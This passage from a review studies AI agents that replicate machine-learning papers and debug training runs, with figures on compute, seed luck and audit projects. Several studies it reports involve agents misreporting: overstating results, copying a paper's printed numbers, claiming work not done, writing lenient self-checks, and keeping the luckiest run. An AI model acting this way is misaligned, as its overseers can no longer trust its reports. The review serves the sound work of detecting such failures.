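*EngGPT2* (2026) reports that its model took about 250,000 GPU-hours in all, 235,000 of them for pretraining, at an assumed €2 an hour. At that price, a follower with €2 million for computing could buy a million GPU-hours, leaving roughly 750,000 for trials after training the final model. The final model would take a quarter of the budget, close to the share that Denain and Wu estimated for MiniMax.

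| Size of each pretraining trial | GPU-hours | Cost | Trials if the follower runs only this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 235,000 | €470,000 | 3 |
| One-tenth | 23,500 | €47,000 | 31 |
| One-hundredth | 2,350 | €4,700 | 319 |

An agent that learns by searching can reasonably work with three hundred trials, but not with three. A larger model allows the same number of trials if the budget grows in proportion, but few teams replicating frontier work can increase theirs that much. By the usual rule of thumb of six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, pretraining the largest K2-Horizon model took about 37 times as much arithmetic as all of EngGPT2's training. Even a trial one-tenth the size of that pretraining run would take nearly four times as much arithmetic as EngGPT2's training.

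The real number of trials is probably lower, because published compute totals tend to cover only the work that went into the final model. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists GPU-hours for each stage of the released model but leaves out tests, discarded runs, retries and ablations.

Small trials also miss some important faults. A team can reduce a trial's compute by shortening it or shrinking the model. A run of one-tenth the length would have ended before the K2-Horizon spike at step 199,555, 44% of the way through pretraining, and before the steep climb in layer 15 of 801-30B, which started at about 2.2 trillion of 11.8 trillion tokens. A smaller model can be trained for the full length, but it may not have the fault.

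Even when a trial runs as planned, the result may not settle which method to use. Cai and colleagues compared two ways of calculating the balance penalty in trials that ran for about 5% of the final length. The benchmark averages were 48.52 and 48.28, from one run each. They had to use their own judgement, and adopted the lower-scoring method because its internal metrics were steadier.

Benchmark scores can mislead during the main run. Between 4.1 trillion and 7 trillion tokens, the average benchmark score of 801-30B stayed near 61, and a team watching only that score might have stopped the run or changed the recipe. When the researchers gave checkpoints from this period the same short round of post-training, scores rose from 65.3 to 66.8 over the period. This 1.5-point gain is only suggestive because they did not repeat the post-training with different random seeds, but a similar rise later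 in the run makes it more convincing. An agent could easily make the wrong call here. In *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026), an agent stopped a training run after only three passes through the data because it had "plateaued", then switched to a method that started out worse.

### Predicting a large run from small ones

Rules like the one for learning rates reduce the number of trials a follower needs. *K2-Horizon* scaled several settings together according to such rules and trained four models of different sizes on the same 22 trillion tokens. Dividing each model's loss by its final value made the four curves nearly coincide. A small model can therefore show roughly what a larger one's curve should look like, and an engineer can compare the two during the larger run.

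The rules predicted the smooth part of the curve much better than the instabilities that led to rollbacks. The K2-Horizon models with 3.7 billion and 32 billion parameters needed at most 1.2 rollbacks per 100,000 steps. The 7-billion model, trained on the same data with the same recipe, needed 3.9, and the largest model needed 13.8 in its first phase. Since the 7-billion model was less stable than one more than four times its size, a team replicating the work could not have predicted the instability from size alone.

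Small trials work better for choosing the mixture of training text. For *LinMix* (2026), researchers trained about 3,000 tiny models on different mixtures in some 700 GPU-hours, less than half the compute used for one run of their four-billion-parameter model. But the best mixture for a tiny model may not be the best for a large one. The K2-Horizon team chose by predicted scores at full size instead of scores in small experiments, which led them to use more web text. Cai and colleagues object that small differences in fitting such predictions become large at trillions of tokens, and that predicting from a series of small runs means assuming that only size changes.

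Public records also help. The K2-Horizon team released its training code, 380 checkpoints and logs from 58 training runs. An agent that sees a strange curve can search these logs for a similar one, as an experienced researcher would search memory, and can look up likely causes in guides such as Hugging Face's. The match is often imperfect. The K2-Horizon models used the AdamW optimiser, so their logs can't contain the numerical failures that another optimiser, Muon, caused in Step 3.5 Flash. No leading firm has published comparable logs for its best models.

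### Agents in firms' own training runs

The clearest accounts of agents repairing large-scale training involve crashes. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else. Claude tested one setting at a time and took about two hours to find the debugging option that was causing the crashes. Anthropic says this work would normally take two or three days. Each test had a clear result because the jobs either crashed or didn't. OpenAI's 79% success rate on monitoring runs covers more cases, but doesn't separate routine checks from emergencies.

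Among followers, MiniMax has made the boldest claim. It reports in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* that its model M2.7 does 30% to 50% of the daily iteration work of its reinforcement learning team, which handles a part of post-training. The model reads logs, diagnoses odd metrics, fixes code and adjusts settings, and people review the major decisions. MiniMax asserts this share without explaining how it arrived at it, or whether it counted hours, tasks or experiments.

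MiniMax also had M2.7 spend 100 rounds improving an internal programming harness, which raised scores on the company's private tests by 30%. The model won medals in 66.6% of its attempts at 22 machine learning competitions from a public benchmark, up from 51.5% for the previous model. Outsiders can check the competition result more easily, but each attempt had one processor for 24 hours, so the result isn't evidence about whether the model can run a cluster.

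M2.7 also succeeded least often of the agents in RECLAIM, and it overstated its results. The two accounts are compatible because MiniMax built its own harness around the model and its researchers check the work. Still, the RECLAIM result makes it important to know how much of M2.7's work at MiniMax people had to redo.

*ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on a seven-billion-parameter model from a Chinese academy, makes the more modest claim that agents launched and monitored experiments and diagnosed failures. Nine of the main contributors rated how independently the agents worked, and gave higher ratings for experiments, monitoring and deployment than for designing the architecture or the learning algorithm. Nine colleagues' opinions are weak evidence of how much time the agents saved, but they fit what OpenAI's researchers said in interviews.

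*No Second Run* gives the most detailed account of pretraining, covering the model 801-30B. The team reports making five diagnoses in about a month, including the load imbalance, and estimates that such work can take months without agents. That estimate is the team's impression, since nobody tried the same diagnoses without agents. The model averaged 73.1 on 13 benchmarks, level with Nvidia's comparable model and behind Alibaba's slightly larger one, which averaged 76.7.

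A newly formed team trained it in three months, but the team had 59 contributors, and several had already published pretraining research together. The team also decided which data faults to investigate first and whether to apply a proposed fix, rather than leaving those decisions to agents. The result is evidence of what capable researchers can do with agents, but much weaker evidence of what a firm without such people could do.

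Developers disagree about whether agents should be able to change a run in progress. In *AutoRL* (2026), four agents watch a reinforcement learning run, and a fifth approves changes and either applies them immediately or restarts from a checkpoint. A researcher sets the budget and the permitted tools beforehand. *Plumbline* (2026) describes a more cautious system for finding errors in training code when the loss looks normal. Its agent chooses which checks to run and suggests causes, but fixed rules determine whether a check has passed, and a person decides on each critical change. This approach makes more sense for a run that a follower can afford only once, because waiting for approval usually does far less harm than a bad change that nobody notices for weeks.

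### No public test at this scale

No public benchmark tests whether an agent can plan, monitor or recover a full-size training run. Even InnovationEval allows only 3,000 GPU-hours, slightly more than a one-hundredth-size trial of EngGPT2 used, and EngGPT2 is itself a small model by current standards. RECLAIM allows far less compute, and its agents already struggled with the most expensive papers. The evidence on larger runs comes from developers describing their own work. Toner and colleagues concluded that existing benchmarks can't measure how far AI research has been automated, and that outsiders depend on the incomplete information companies choose to release.

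Cost is an obstacle, since a single attempt at EngGPT2's modest scale would cost €470,000 and comparing agents would take more than one. Testing diagnosis alone would be cheaper. An evaluator could give an agent the K2-Horizon logs only up to the spike at step 199,555 and ask whether to restart, roll back or change a setting. The evaluator could then compare the agent's answer with what the engineers did, although nobody would know whether a different answer might have worked better. The logs are public, so the evaluator would also have to make sure that the agent had not already read what happened next.

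## Checking whether a replication has succeeded

When a run finishes, the follower compares its result with the paper's. If they don't match, the agent may have made a mistake, the paper may be wrong, or the paper may leave out a detail that the result depends on. The follower should fix its code if the agent erred, drop the method if the paper is wrong, and keep searching if a detail is missing. Misjudging the cause either wastes money or leads the follower to drop a useful method.

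Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026) give a made-up example in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*. A paper's table lists the root mean squared errors of two models as 0.80 and 0.60, but an agent that runs the authors' script gets 0.64 and 0.36. If the agent only compares numbers, it will report that the result does not replicate. Someone used to such tables would notice that the agent's numbers are the squares of the published ones, so the script probably skips the final square root. The agent ran the code correctly and the table is right, but the released code lacks that step.

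Some of this diagnosis can be done by procedure. If the released code, run unchanged, gives the paper's number, the fault is in the follower's own version. If there is no released code, the follower can first reproduce the baseline that the paper improves on. When the baseline matches and the new method falls short, the data and the evaluation are probably sound, and the problem is in the method or its settings. The follower then tries the settings that the paper leaves unstated. If one of them reproduces the number, the paper left out a necessary detail. If none does, that is evidence against the paper but not proof, because nobody can try everything, and the follower has to judge when to stop looking.

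The most likely cause of a missed target also depends on where the target came from. Outsiders can run a leader's public model on a benchmark and confirm its score, so a follower that misses that score should suspect its own work or a missing detail. Conference papers deserve less trust. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used an AI checker to look for mistakes in published papers, such as wrong formulas and miscalculated tables, and human experts confirmed 263 of the 316 possible mistakes they reviewed. The average number of mistakes per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Most were minor, so a paper with six mistakes may still have a sound main result.

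### Replicating a whole conference

In the summer of 2026, Hugging Face invited the public to reproduce ICML 2026 papers with coding agents. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 people took part over 19 days and produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers, covering 35,908 separate claims.

A logbook had to contain enough evidence for someone else to check it. Hugging Face's instructions for the agents, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, required one page per major claim. Software recorded each command with its output and running time, and the agents had to publish their scripts, logs and trained models. An automated judge then assigned verdicts based on the logbooks. The organisers checked the prize winners' logbooks by hand.

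The judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers, and 266 papers (12%) reproduced fully. It found at least one falsified or contested claim in 23%. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. The true rate of disagreement is higher than 242 in 2,226, because a paper with only one logbook cannot show a conflict.

The 23% is hard to interpret because the papers have about 16 claims each. Suppose agents tested all 16 claims of a sound paper, with a 1% chance of wrongly rejecting each one. The chance of at least one false rejection would be 1 − 0.99^16, or about 15%. Some of the rejections were mistakes. Dong and colleagues report that the organisers withdrew one after finding that the reproduction had compared running times in different units.

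Many of the remaining doubts came from small tests. Agents were asked to run at least one substantial experiment wherever that was feasible, and could run a clearly labelled "toy" version only when it was not. They could also replace a proprietary model with an open one of similar class without calling the result a toy, provided that the original model was not the paper's own contribution. This is a reasonable way to save resources, but it can change the result. One team reported on Hugging Face that a paper's claimed 18% "does not reproduce at reduced scale". Readers can't tell from this whether the claim is false or the effect needs the full-size experiment.

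Small tests can also appear to confirm false claims. Abid's list of confirmed faults includes counterexamples that appear only late in a run, which short experiments had missed. It also includes a flawed theorem, a loss function that differed between the theory and the code, and a score distorted by padding tokens, the filler that makes inputs equally long. Some authors accepted the findings and started on corrections. Abid concludes that people still have to spot flawed assumptions, interpret long-run behaviour and judge non-numerical results.

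### Full reruns and code audits

SAI's review of the top-rated ICML papers relied on released code. Huxiu reports that only 34 of the 105 completed reruns confirmed more than 40% of a paper's claims, and that SAI reproduced 28% to 30% of the median paper's claims. When SAI excluded experiments that never ran, stopped early or needed more hardware than was available, the median rose to between 42% and 50%. A good part of the shortfall therefore came from the limits of SAI's check.

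Some papers were plainly at fault. One advertised a method that trains only 0.77% of a base model's parameters, but the released model had 6.31% of them trained. Another included a table of scores from a judge model, but the released code contained neither the judge model nor a script to calculate the scores. Four papers depended on models that have since gone offline, so nobody can repeat that work.

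Rerun costs also vary widely around SAI's median. At Google Cloud's list prices, on which the median is based, 17 of the 105 papers would cost more than $100,000 to rerun, and the most expensive would cost nearly $2.2 million.

Auditing a paper's code takes fewer resources than rerunning the whole experiment. *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, by Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, presents AuditOwl, an agent that compares a paper's claims with its code. A second pass then tries to refute each finding. Of 100 randomly chosen empirical papers, 87 had code that the agent could retrieve. It raised 609 discrepancies, a median of seven per paper, and rated 388 of them as medium or high severity. The most common were incomplete code and mismatches between the paper's description and its code.

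| Project | Papers checked | Method | Papers that passed in full or nearly so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 2,226 from ICML 2026 | Agents tested claims, often at small scale | 266 (12%), fully reproduced |
| SAI | 105 from ICML 2026 | Reruns of the released experiments | 8 (8%), more than 80% of claims |
| AuditOwl | 100 from NeurIPS 2025 | Comparison of paper and code | 8%, code found for every result traced |

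The three percentages measure different things, and none of them means that nine papers in ten are wrong. AuditOwl's 8% means that for most papers, some of the code behind the results is missing or hard to find. Omissions like these make a follower's replication fail. *Release-code audit* (2026), one of the ICML logbooks, describes a repository with a README, three notebooks and one other file, but no list of software versions, no raw logs and no guide to which notebook cell produced which figure.

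### How agents' own reports mislead

In RECLAIM, agents claimed 128 reproductions and the grader confirmed 73. A report can be wrong even when its number is right, for example if the agent copied the number from the paper. Dong and colleagues cite a test on social science papers in which agents did slightly better when they had the paper. But when missing materials made reproduction impossible, the agents sometimes returned the paper's printed numbers.

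A follower can guard against this by having a separate program trace the reported value to the command that produced it, as the RECLAIM grader did. This is better than hiding the target number from the agent, because the agent often finds its bugs by comparing its result with the target.

Tracing is possible only if the agent keeps its files. *Beyond the Text* (2026) examined 188 repositories produced by automated research agents. The dataset or the trained parameters were unavailable in 79 of them, and ten had no source code.

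### The best of ten identical runs

Agents in InnovationEval repeated near-identical training runs and kept the luckiest. How much luck this buys is easy to calculate.

Suppose that runs differing only in their random seed have scores that follow a normal distribution, with a standard deviation σ of 0.5 points. The chance that all n runs stay within x points above the average is Φ(x/σ)^n, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The best of n runs therefore beats the average by an expected σ × c_n, where

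c_n = ∫ z · n · φ(z) · Φ(z)^(n−1) dz

and φ is the normal density. For ten runs c_n is 1.54, so the expected gain is 0.5 × 1.54, or about 0.77 points, from a change that does nothing.

| Identical runs | c_n | Expected gain of the best run over the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.28 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.58 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 points |

To catch this, the follower reruns the winning version with fresh seeds, discards the score that won, and compares the new average with the average of an equal number of fresh baseline runs. It has to choose the number of runs and the pass mark beforehand. With five runs of each, the standard error of the difference is 0.5 × √(1/5 + 1/5), or 0.32 points. If the pass mark is 1.645 standard errors, or 0.52 points, a useless change passes 5% of the time, and a change with a true gain of 0.77 points passes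 nearly 80% of the time.

Detecting smaller gains takes many more runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of 0.5 points, the follower needs 13 runs of each version, and for a gain of 0.25 points it needs 50 runs of each. Many of the improvements in a frontier recipe are probably small, so a strict test of each one would take a great deal of compute.

If fresh runs would take too much compute, the follower can correct for the number of tries. A gain of one point over a well-measured baseline is two standard deviations. A single run of a useless change gains that much 2.3% of the time, but the best of ten runs does so 1 − 0.977^10, or about 21%, of the time. The follower has to take the number of tries from the cluster's job records, because agents do not always report their repeated runs.

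Prime Intellect's eight-run rule for its speedrun is a version of the fresh-seed test. The rule still needs a limit on attempts, because an agent that took the eight-run test ten times and kept its best average would gain about 0.27 points by luck.

The same arithmetic can make an honest replication look like a failure. If the original researchers reported the best of their ten runs, a team that repeats the experiment perfectly will fall 0.77 points short on average, and a single run will match or beat the published number only one time in eleven. Even if both teams' code is correct, the second team could spend weeks looking for a missing detail that does not exist.

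### Open problems with no number to match

Followers also need to check work that has no published number to match, such as an agent's search for a leader's secret method. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents do such work and report it. They asked ten scientists, nearly all current or former staff of US national laboratories, for unpublished follow-ups to their own papers in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. Each scientist listed the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. Nine agents attempted all 15 follow-ups, with the original code and data, internet access and no time limit.

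A model judge, GPT-6 Astra, checked four times whether each of the 135 submissions was honest, complete and up to the scientist's standard. No submission passed, and 114 failed the integrity check. In 90 submissions the paper and the code did not match, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed work it had not done. Only three agents passed the integrity check on any problem: GPT-6 Astra on 11 of 15, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four.

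The zero result is partly due to strict grading, which rejected a submission if it failed a single condition. When Lee and colleagues required only 90% of the conditions, GPT-6 Astra met the scientists' bar on four of the 15 problems. The problems are also harder than replication. The failures of honesty are more directly relevant, because an agent can misdescribe a replication just as easily.

Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 submissions and found lenient self-checking in 58. In one, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four types of mathematical function at two settings but scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a program to check that every run had finished, but based the check on the schedule instead of the original plan. The program reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned runs had never started. Each later review relied on that program.

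Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the submissions by hand and found 53 that the agents' files did not support. Of these, 47 did appear in the files, but as the result of something else. For example, an agent might report the baseline's score as the new method's, one seed's result as an average, or a standard deviation as a mean. A program that only checks whether a number appears somewhere in the files would accept 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers.

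Whether an agent invents results or mislabels real ones matters when choosing a remedy. An agent that invents results would be hard to use at all, but if it mislabels real results, a follower can recover the right numbers from the logs of the experiments it ran.

### Where checking by agents has worked

The strongest evidence for agents comes from cases where they checked other people's work. Eleven researchers reviewed 120 of AuditOwl's findings and judged 1.7% incorrect, or 10% if they included trivial ones. A finding cites a particular place in the paper and in the code, so a person can verify it quickly.

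Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that uses no language model and certifies a number only if the surrounding words match the label of the result it came from. People agreed with 78 of its 85 certifications, but it certified only about a quarter of all the numbers. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence, recognised nearly all the supported numbers but also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones. On claims held back from tuning, the two methods agreed on 52, and 51 of those were right. An uncertified number is not necessarily false, because most of the numbers the program left uncertified were supported.

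Dong and colleagues used an agent to check papers before publication at a conference, STAI-X 2026. For 36 papers, authors filled in a checklist explaining how to produce each table and figure, and the agent then tried to produce them. It failed on 85 of the 133 tables and figures, but classified 68 of those failures as needing no action from the authors. Many needed too much computation to finish within the 30-minute limit. After human review, ten teams received a total of 20 issues. All ten updated their code, and the reviewers eventually closed every issue.

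A follower copying a leader cannot count on the authors to fill in a checklist. Dong and colleagues reran the audit on the ten papers that had issues, with and without the authors' answers. The agent asked for a correction or clarification in 58% of its assessments when it had the answers and in 72% when the checklist was blank. Some of the extra requests came from misunderstandings that an author's note would have prevented. The notes could also mislead. In one case they led the agents to assemble a table from saved results, and only an agent without the notes discovered that the code generating the data used a different threshold from the paper's.

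Human reviewers also overruled the agent. In one case it reported that code was missing when the calculation was in another file. Other checkers have made cruder mistakes. An automated audit of a paper at Agents4Science, a conference for papers written by AI, listed the code's use of "gpt-5", "o3" and "o4-mini" as a critical fault. Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* states that these models do not exist. OpenAI released all three in 2025, but the checker had no information about them.

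Changing the judge can also change the verdict. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions from *Into the Unknown*, it passed 12 on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6. Both judges ranked the groups of agents in the same order. A follower can therefore trust a model judge more to choose between agents than to decide whether a particular result is sound.

### What human checking costs

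Machine checking takes much less time than the work it checks. In *Into the Unknown*, the agents took 1,943 hours to produce their submissions, and the judge took 63 hours to evaluate them, about 28 minutes each. In Dong and colleagues' repeat experiment, the median audit took 40 minutes per paper.

Human checking can cost more than the replication attempts themselves. In RECLAIM, 396 attempts cost $4,835. If an experienced engineer costs $100 an hour and spends an hour checking each attempt, the checking would cost $39,600, eight times as much as the attempts. If a model judge screens the attempts first, and the engineer reads only the 73 that it confirms and a tenth of the rest, the checking would cost about $10,500. Including that would still raise the cost of each confirmed reproduction from $66 to about $210. The hourly rate and the hour per attempt are assumptions, but under most plausible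 values a follower replicating many small results would probably spend more on people than on computing.

The balance reverses as experiments grow. At SAI's median of $8,900 per paper, a day of an engineer's time adds less than a tenth to the cost. The main expense becomes the repeated runs that rule out luck, which are unaffordable for a full training run. Five runs each of a new recipe and the old one, at EngGPT2's pretraining cost of €470,000, would come to €4.7 million. A follower has to run its seed tests on smaller models. The result may not hold at full size, so the follower also has to rely on someone's judgement.

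Agents can do most of the checking by volume. They can rerun code, trace numbers to logs and list discrepancies, and software can count the runs. People still have to set the pass mark before the work begins, settle disputed cases and decide whether a method goes into the main run. The number of disputes is hard to reduce. In a Stanford talk, *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI*, the speaker described 50 packages of evidence that agents had assembled about published papers, and said that authors and experts still had to judge the findings.

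A follower can save effort by asking only whether a method improves its own model, whereas a conference reviewer asks whether the paper is right. The follower can test this against its own baseline without the authors' help. If the method fails only because one setting is missing, though, the follower may drop something that works for others. It would take an experienced person to suspect this, and a firm without one would have little reason to look again.

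## Recording craft as written procedures and trained judgement

In RECLAIM, one agent repaired a bug that made the released program for TAMI ignore a setting the user had chosen. Anyone who has the corrected program can run it, but it fixes only TAMI. To benefit on the next paper, a team needs a more general lesson, such as a rule that every training program must print the settings it actually uses. That rule covers only one kind of mistake, and it doesn't explain what led the agent to read that part of the code.

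Others can nearly always run an agent's solution, but the skill behind it may not be preserved. Developers can keep more of that skill either by writing it down as instructions and checks for agents to follow, or by training a model on enough attempts that it makes better decisions without instructions.

### Written skills and completion tests

Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code can load "skills", which are folders of instructions and small programs, each for one kind of task. Some skills are meant for AI research. For example, *AI-Research Agents in the Wild* (2026), which catalogues public projects, lists a repository called AI-Research-SKILLs.

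Hans and Bilionis, two engineers at Purdue University, wrote a skill that coding agents can use to replicate papers without the original code, described in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026). The agent goes through a paper and lists every computational claim it has to reproduce as a target. Before it has a result, it writes down where the claim appears, what output it needs and how it will judge a match. It then works on one target at a time. Where the paper leaves out a detail, the agent records the gap as a question, along with the assumption it chose and the experiment that tested it. A small program logs every run, including failures, with its command, its errors and a digital fingerprint of its output.

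Other programs check whether a target counts as matched. They require a successful run that produced the output, a link from the code to the passages it implements, a comparison under the rule chosen earlier, and an entry in the final report. They also compare fingerprints to detect figures copied from the paper. The replication is complete only when every target has passed and the report exists, whatever the agent claims in its last message. If the agent stops early, up to ten queued messages prompt it to continue in the same folder.

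Hans and Bilionis tried the skill on four papers, three times each, using OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The papers apply machine learning to physical systems, for example by training a network to obey a known equation or working out a system's equations from measurements. The agent recorded 158 targets over the 12 runs and matched all of them.

| Paper's subject | Targets listed in each run | Typical time per run | Experiments later replaced (three runs) | Claims judged by the same type of rule every time |
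|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring physical fields with their uncertainty | 8, 8, 25 | 2.2 hours | 3 | 8 of 11 |
| Solving equations with neural networks | 8, 8, 8 | 5.0 hours | 11 | 4 of 8 |
| Estimating an equation's coefficients with neural networks | 9, 9, 15 | 6.9 hours | 10 | 5 of 11 |
| Finding a system's equations from data | 20, 20, 20 | 1.9 hours | 1 | 19 of 20 |

The success rate was the same in every run, but the runs differed considerably. In one run the agent split the first paper into three times as many targets as in the other two, because it treated each panel of a figure separately. Its standard for a match also varied, sometimes requiring a number to agree and sometimes only the general pattern. Its error on one coefficient was 7.3% in the first run, 0.14% in the second and 0.014% in the third.

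Hans and Bilionis separately compared 13 numerical results from each set of runs with fixed thresholds, which they based mostly on the accuracy the papers reported. Of the 39 comparisons, 37 were within the threshold. The other two had errors of 4.8% against a limit of 1% and 16.4% against a limit of 10%. Both had counted as matched because the agent had written the more lenient rule itself. Claude Fable 5's completeness check had the same weakness, since it tested the schedule when it should have tested the plan.

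Four papers is also a very small sample. A skill that worked on only 47% of papers would still succeed on four out of four about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). The extra runs hardly help, since three runs on one paper are weak evidence of how the skill would do on another. The papers weren't chosen at random either. Bilionis co-authored one of them, and they date from 2016 to 2023, so GPT-5.4 may well have been trained on public code for some of the methods. Hans and Bilionis also never ran the agent without the skill, and they acknowledge that they can't say how much difference it made.

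Still, the design deals with a problem that ruined many RECLAIM runs, where agents had sensible written instructions but often ignored them. Here the program doesn't mark the work as finished until the agent has done what the instructions require. An agent can still satisfy the program with a lenient rule, but it can't forget a target.

The craft in this folder is mostly discipline. The folder contains no advice on any particular paper or method, so the agent had to work through the awkward training problems on its own. In one run on the second paper it carried out 71 experiments and replaced 11 of them, while the other two runs needed 12 each and replaced none. Hans and Bilionis kept the runs separate to measure how much they varied. A firm would instead start each run with the notes from the last one. Anyone can now do that with these papers, because Hans and Bilionis released the skill,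 the prompts and all 12 working folders.

### Practising replication until it becomes judgement

Some decisions are hard to turn into a check, such as how far an experiment can be scaled down before it stops testing the paper's claim. The company Inherent tried to train a model to make such decisions. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) point out that nobody recorded the process by which researchers produced the figures in their papers, so no model could have learned it by reading, and they had a model practise instead.

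The researchers first built a set of exercises called Replica. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro went through 100 well-known papers published between 1990 and 2026 and blanked out the figures that show results. Each missing figure became one task, and the researchers inspected all 310 by hand. They used the 242 tasks from machine learning papers for training and the 68 from papers that apply AI to other sciences for testing. An agent receives the paper without the figure and has to produce the figure by running the experiment. It has 60 minutes, one-seventh of an H200 processor and internet access. Most of the original experiments don't fit within these limits, so the agent has to design the most faithful smaller version it can.

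Success can't be measured by comparing two pictures, since an agent might draw the right curve without doing the experiment. For each task, Claude Opus 4.7 therefore wrote a rubric, a list of what a good replication should contain, without seeing the original figure. GPT-5.5 then acted as judge. It could read the agent's code and logs, rerun the code and look at the original figure, and it scored five things from 0 to 1:

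- how closely the new figure resembles the old one
- how well it supports the paper's claim
- whether the experiment follows the paper's method
- how well the agent used its computing
- whether the agent was honest

The researchers trained Faraday from Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters. Faraday writes little of the code. It hands the coding to an agent running a much larger OpenAI model, reads the results and decides what to do next, somewhat as a senior researcher directs an assistant. At each training step, Faraday made eight attempts at each of ten tasks, and the judge scored them all. Training then made the choices in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse ones less likely. The judge also estimated which decisions in an attempt had mattered most, and those received more of the credit or blame. When the researchers left out these estimates, training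 collapsed within about 50 steps.

The 659 steps amounted to roughly 53,000 attempts. Even if every attempt had used its full time limit, the agents' experiments would have taken only about 5,300 GPU-hours. That excludes the coding agent, the judge and the training itself, which may have cost much more, though a well-funded follower could afford the total.

On the 68 test tasks, Faraday scored 6% higher on average than Claude Opus 4.8 and 8% higher than GPT-5.5, and beat both on 60% of tasks. On the 242 tasks it had trained on, it beat both on 73%. The untrained Qwen model scored lowest with the same software and coding assistant, so the improvement came from training.

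Some of Faraday's attempts show what it had learned. One task required training a small network to produce signals at regular intervals. Training failed at first, and the coding agent began setting the network's parameters by hand to give the right signal. Faraday stopped it and found a training method that worked. On another task, about how prediction improves with more data, Faraday repeated each measurement five times and reported the spread, while the best GPT-5.5 attempt measured each point once.

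### Whether written advice could have done the same

Falck and colleagues also tested whether better instructions would close the gap. GPT-5.5 attempted the training tasks for 24 rounds. After each round, Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote GPT-5.5's instructions using every attempt so far and the judge's comments. The final instructions correctly described GPT-5.5's mistakes, but the model's scores hardly improved.

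As in RECLAIM, an agent can read an accurate description of its own mistake and then repeat it. But the comparison with Faraday is a little unfair to written procedures, because the instructions drew on 1,920 attempts and Faraday on about 53,000. The instructions were also only advice that no program enforced. A fairer comparison would give GPT-5.5 something like Hans and Bilionis's completion tests, but nobody has run one.

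The more serious doubt is that some of Faraday's lead could come from learning what GPT-5.5 scores highly, even though Faraday never saw the rubrics. GPT-5.5's scores guided all of Faraday's training but none of Claude's, and GPT-5.5 also scored the final comparison.

The human rankings were meant to address this, and they help somewhat. In one study, 11 people who had a PhD or were working towards one ranked attempts by Faraday, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without knowing which was which. They put Faraday first in 29 of 41 rankings, when chance would give about 14. But the researchers had chosen only cases in which the judge already placed Faraday well ahead. The result therefore shows that people tend to agree with the judge when it places one attempt well ahead, but not that they would prefer Faraday on an ordinary task, as Falck and colleagues acknowledge.

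In the other study, 19 people ranked attempts on which two versions of the judge disagreed. They sided with the rubric version 63% of the time, which could easily be chance. They also disagreed a lot with one another. The average correlation between two people's rankings was 0.30, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. If experienced researchers differ this much about what makes a good replication, a model that learns judgement from them learns only one version of it.

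Faraday's skill also comes from very small experiments. The researchers tested it on eight larger tasks, with up to eight hours and eight processors each, and it beat Claude on five. Each agent tried each task once, and nobody checked the judge against people at that size. The largest task allowed 64 GPU-hours, less than RECLAIM's biggest allowance. Falck and colleagues kept the training tasks short partly so that the model could get through enough of them, and a model can practise an hour-long experiment 53,000 times. Judgement about long runs would be hard to teach the same way, because no firm can afford thousands of full training runs for practice.

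For most of its training, Faraday directed a cheap coding model, GPT-5.4 mini. When the researchers had a version trained only with that model direct GPT-5.5 instead, its scores rose without further training. So a firm might be able to train judgement once and keep it through several generations of coding agents, though one substitution is weak evidence for that.

### Learning from another agent's logs

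Faraday learned from its own attempts, but it is cheaper to train a model on the logs of a stronger one. Papers and finished code leave out failed experiments and debugging, but an agent's log contains both. *ML-AutoResearch* had GPT-5 invent 1,000 small research topics and turned 555 of them into working tasks. It then collected about 34,000 logs of GPT-5 attempting these tasks, kept the better half, and trained small Qwen models to imitate GPT-5 step by step.

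The small models improved by 6% to 9% on a public set of machine learning tasks. On a second set, the score of the largest, with 14 billion parameters, rose from 0.13 to 0.42, although scores varied widely between repeated evaluations. Logs from Qwen3-32B, which anyone can download, also improved the two larger students, so the logs need not come from a leading firm's model. A follower could therefore train on logs of its own agents' everyday work, if it can tell the good attempts from the bad.

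That kind of record now exists in public on a larger scale. In November 2026, researchers from alphaXiv, MIT, Stanford and other institutions published an experiment in which 936 agents, run by 35 human laboratories, wrote 936 studies in twelve weeks. Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, reports that people provided hardware, budgets and topics but were not supposed to write code or fix bugs. The agents posted their studies to a shared server, exchanged about 9,500 messages in chat rooms they had set up themselves, and kept a ledger that links 1.92 million reported numbers to the files they came from. *AgentRxiv* (2025) had already built a server where separate groups of agents could search for each other's reports, but the new archive is much larger. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, notes that its papers, code, reviews and chat logs are all public.

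The failures may be the most valuable part for someone who wants to learn how experiments go. Only 22.6% of the studies reported that their main hypothesis was supported. Of the 62 agents in the first laboratory, 20 openly withdrew or amended something they had claimed before the study came out, and readers can see those corrections too.

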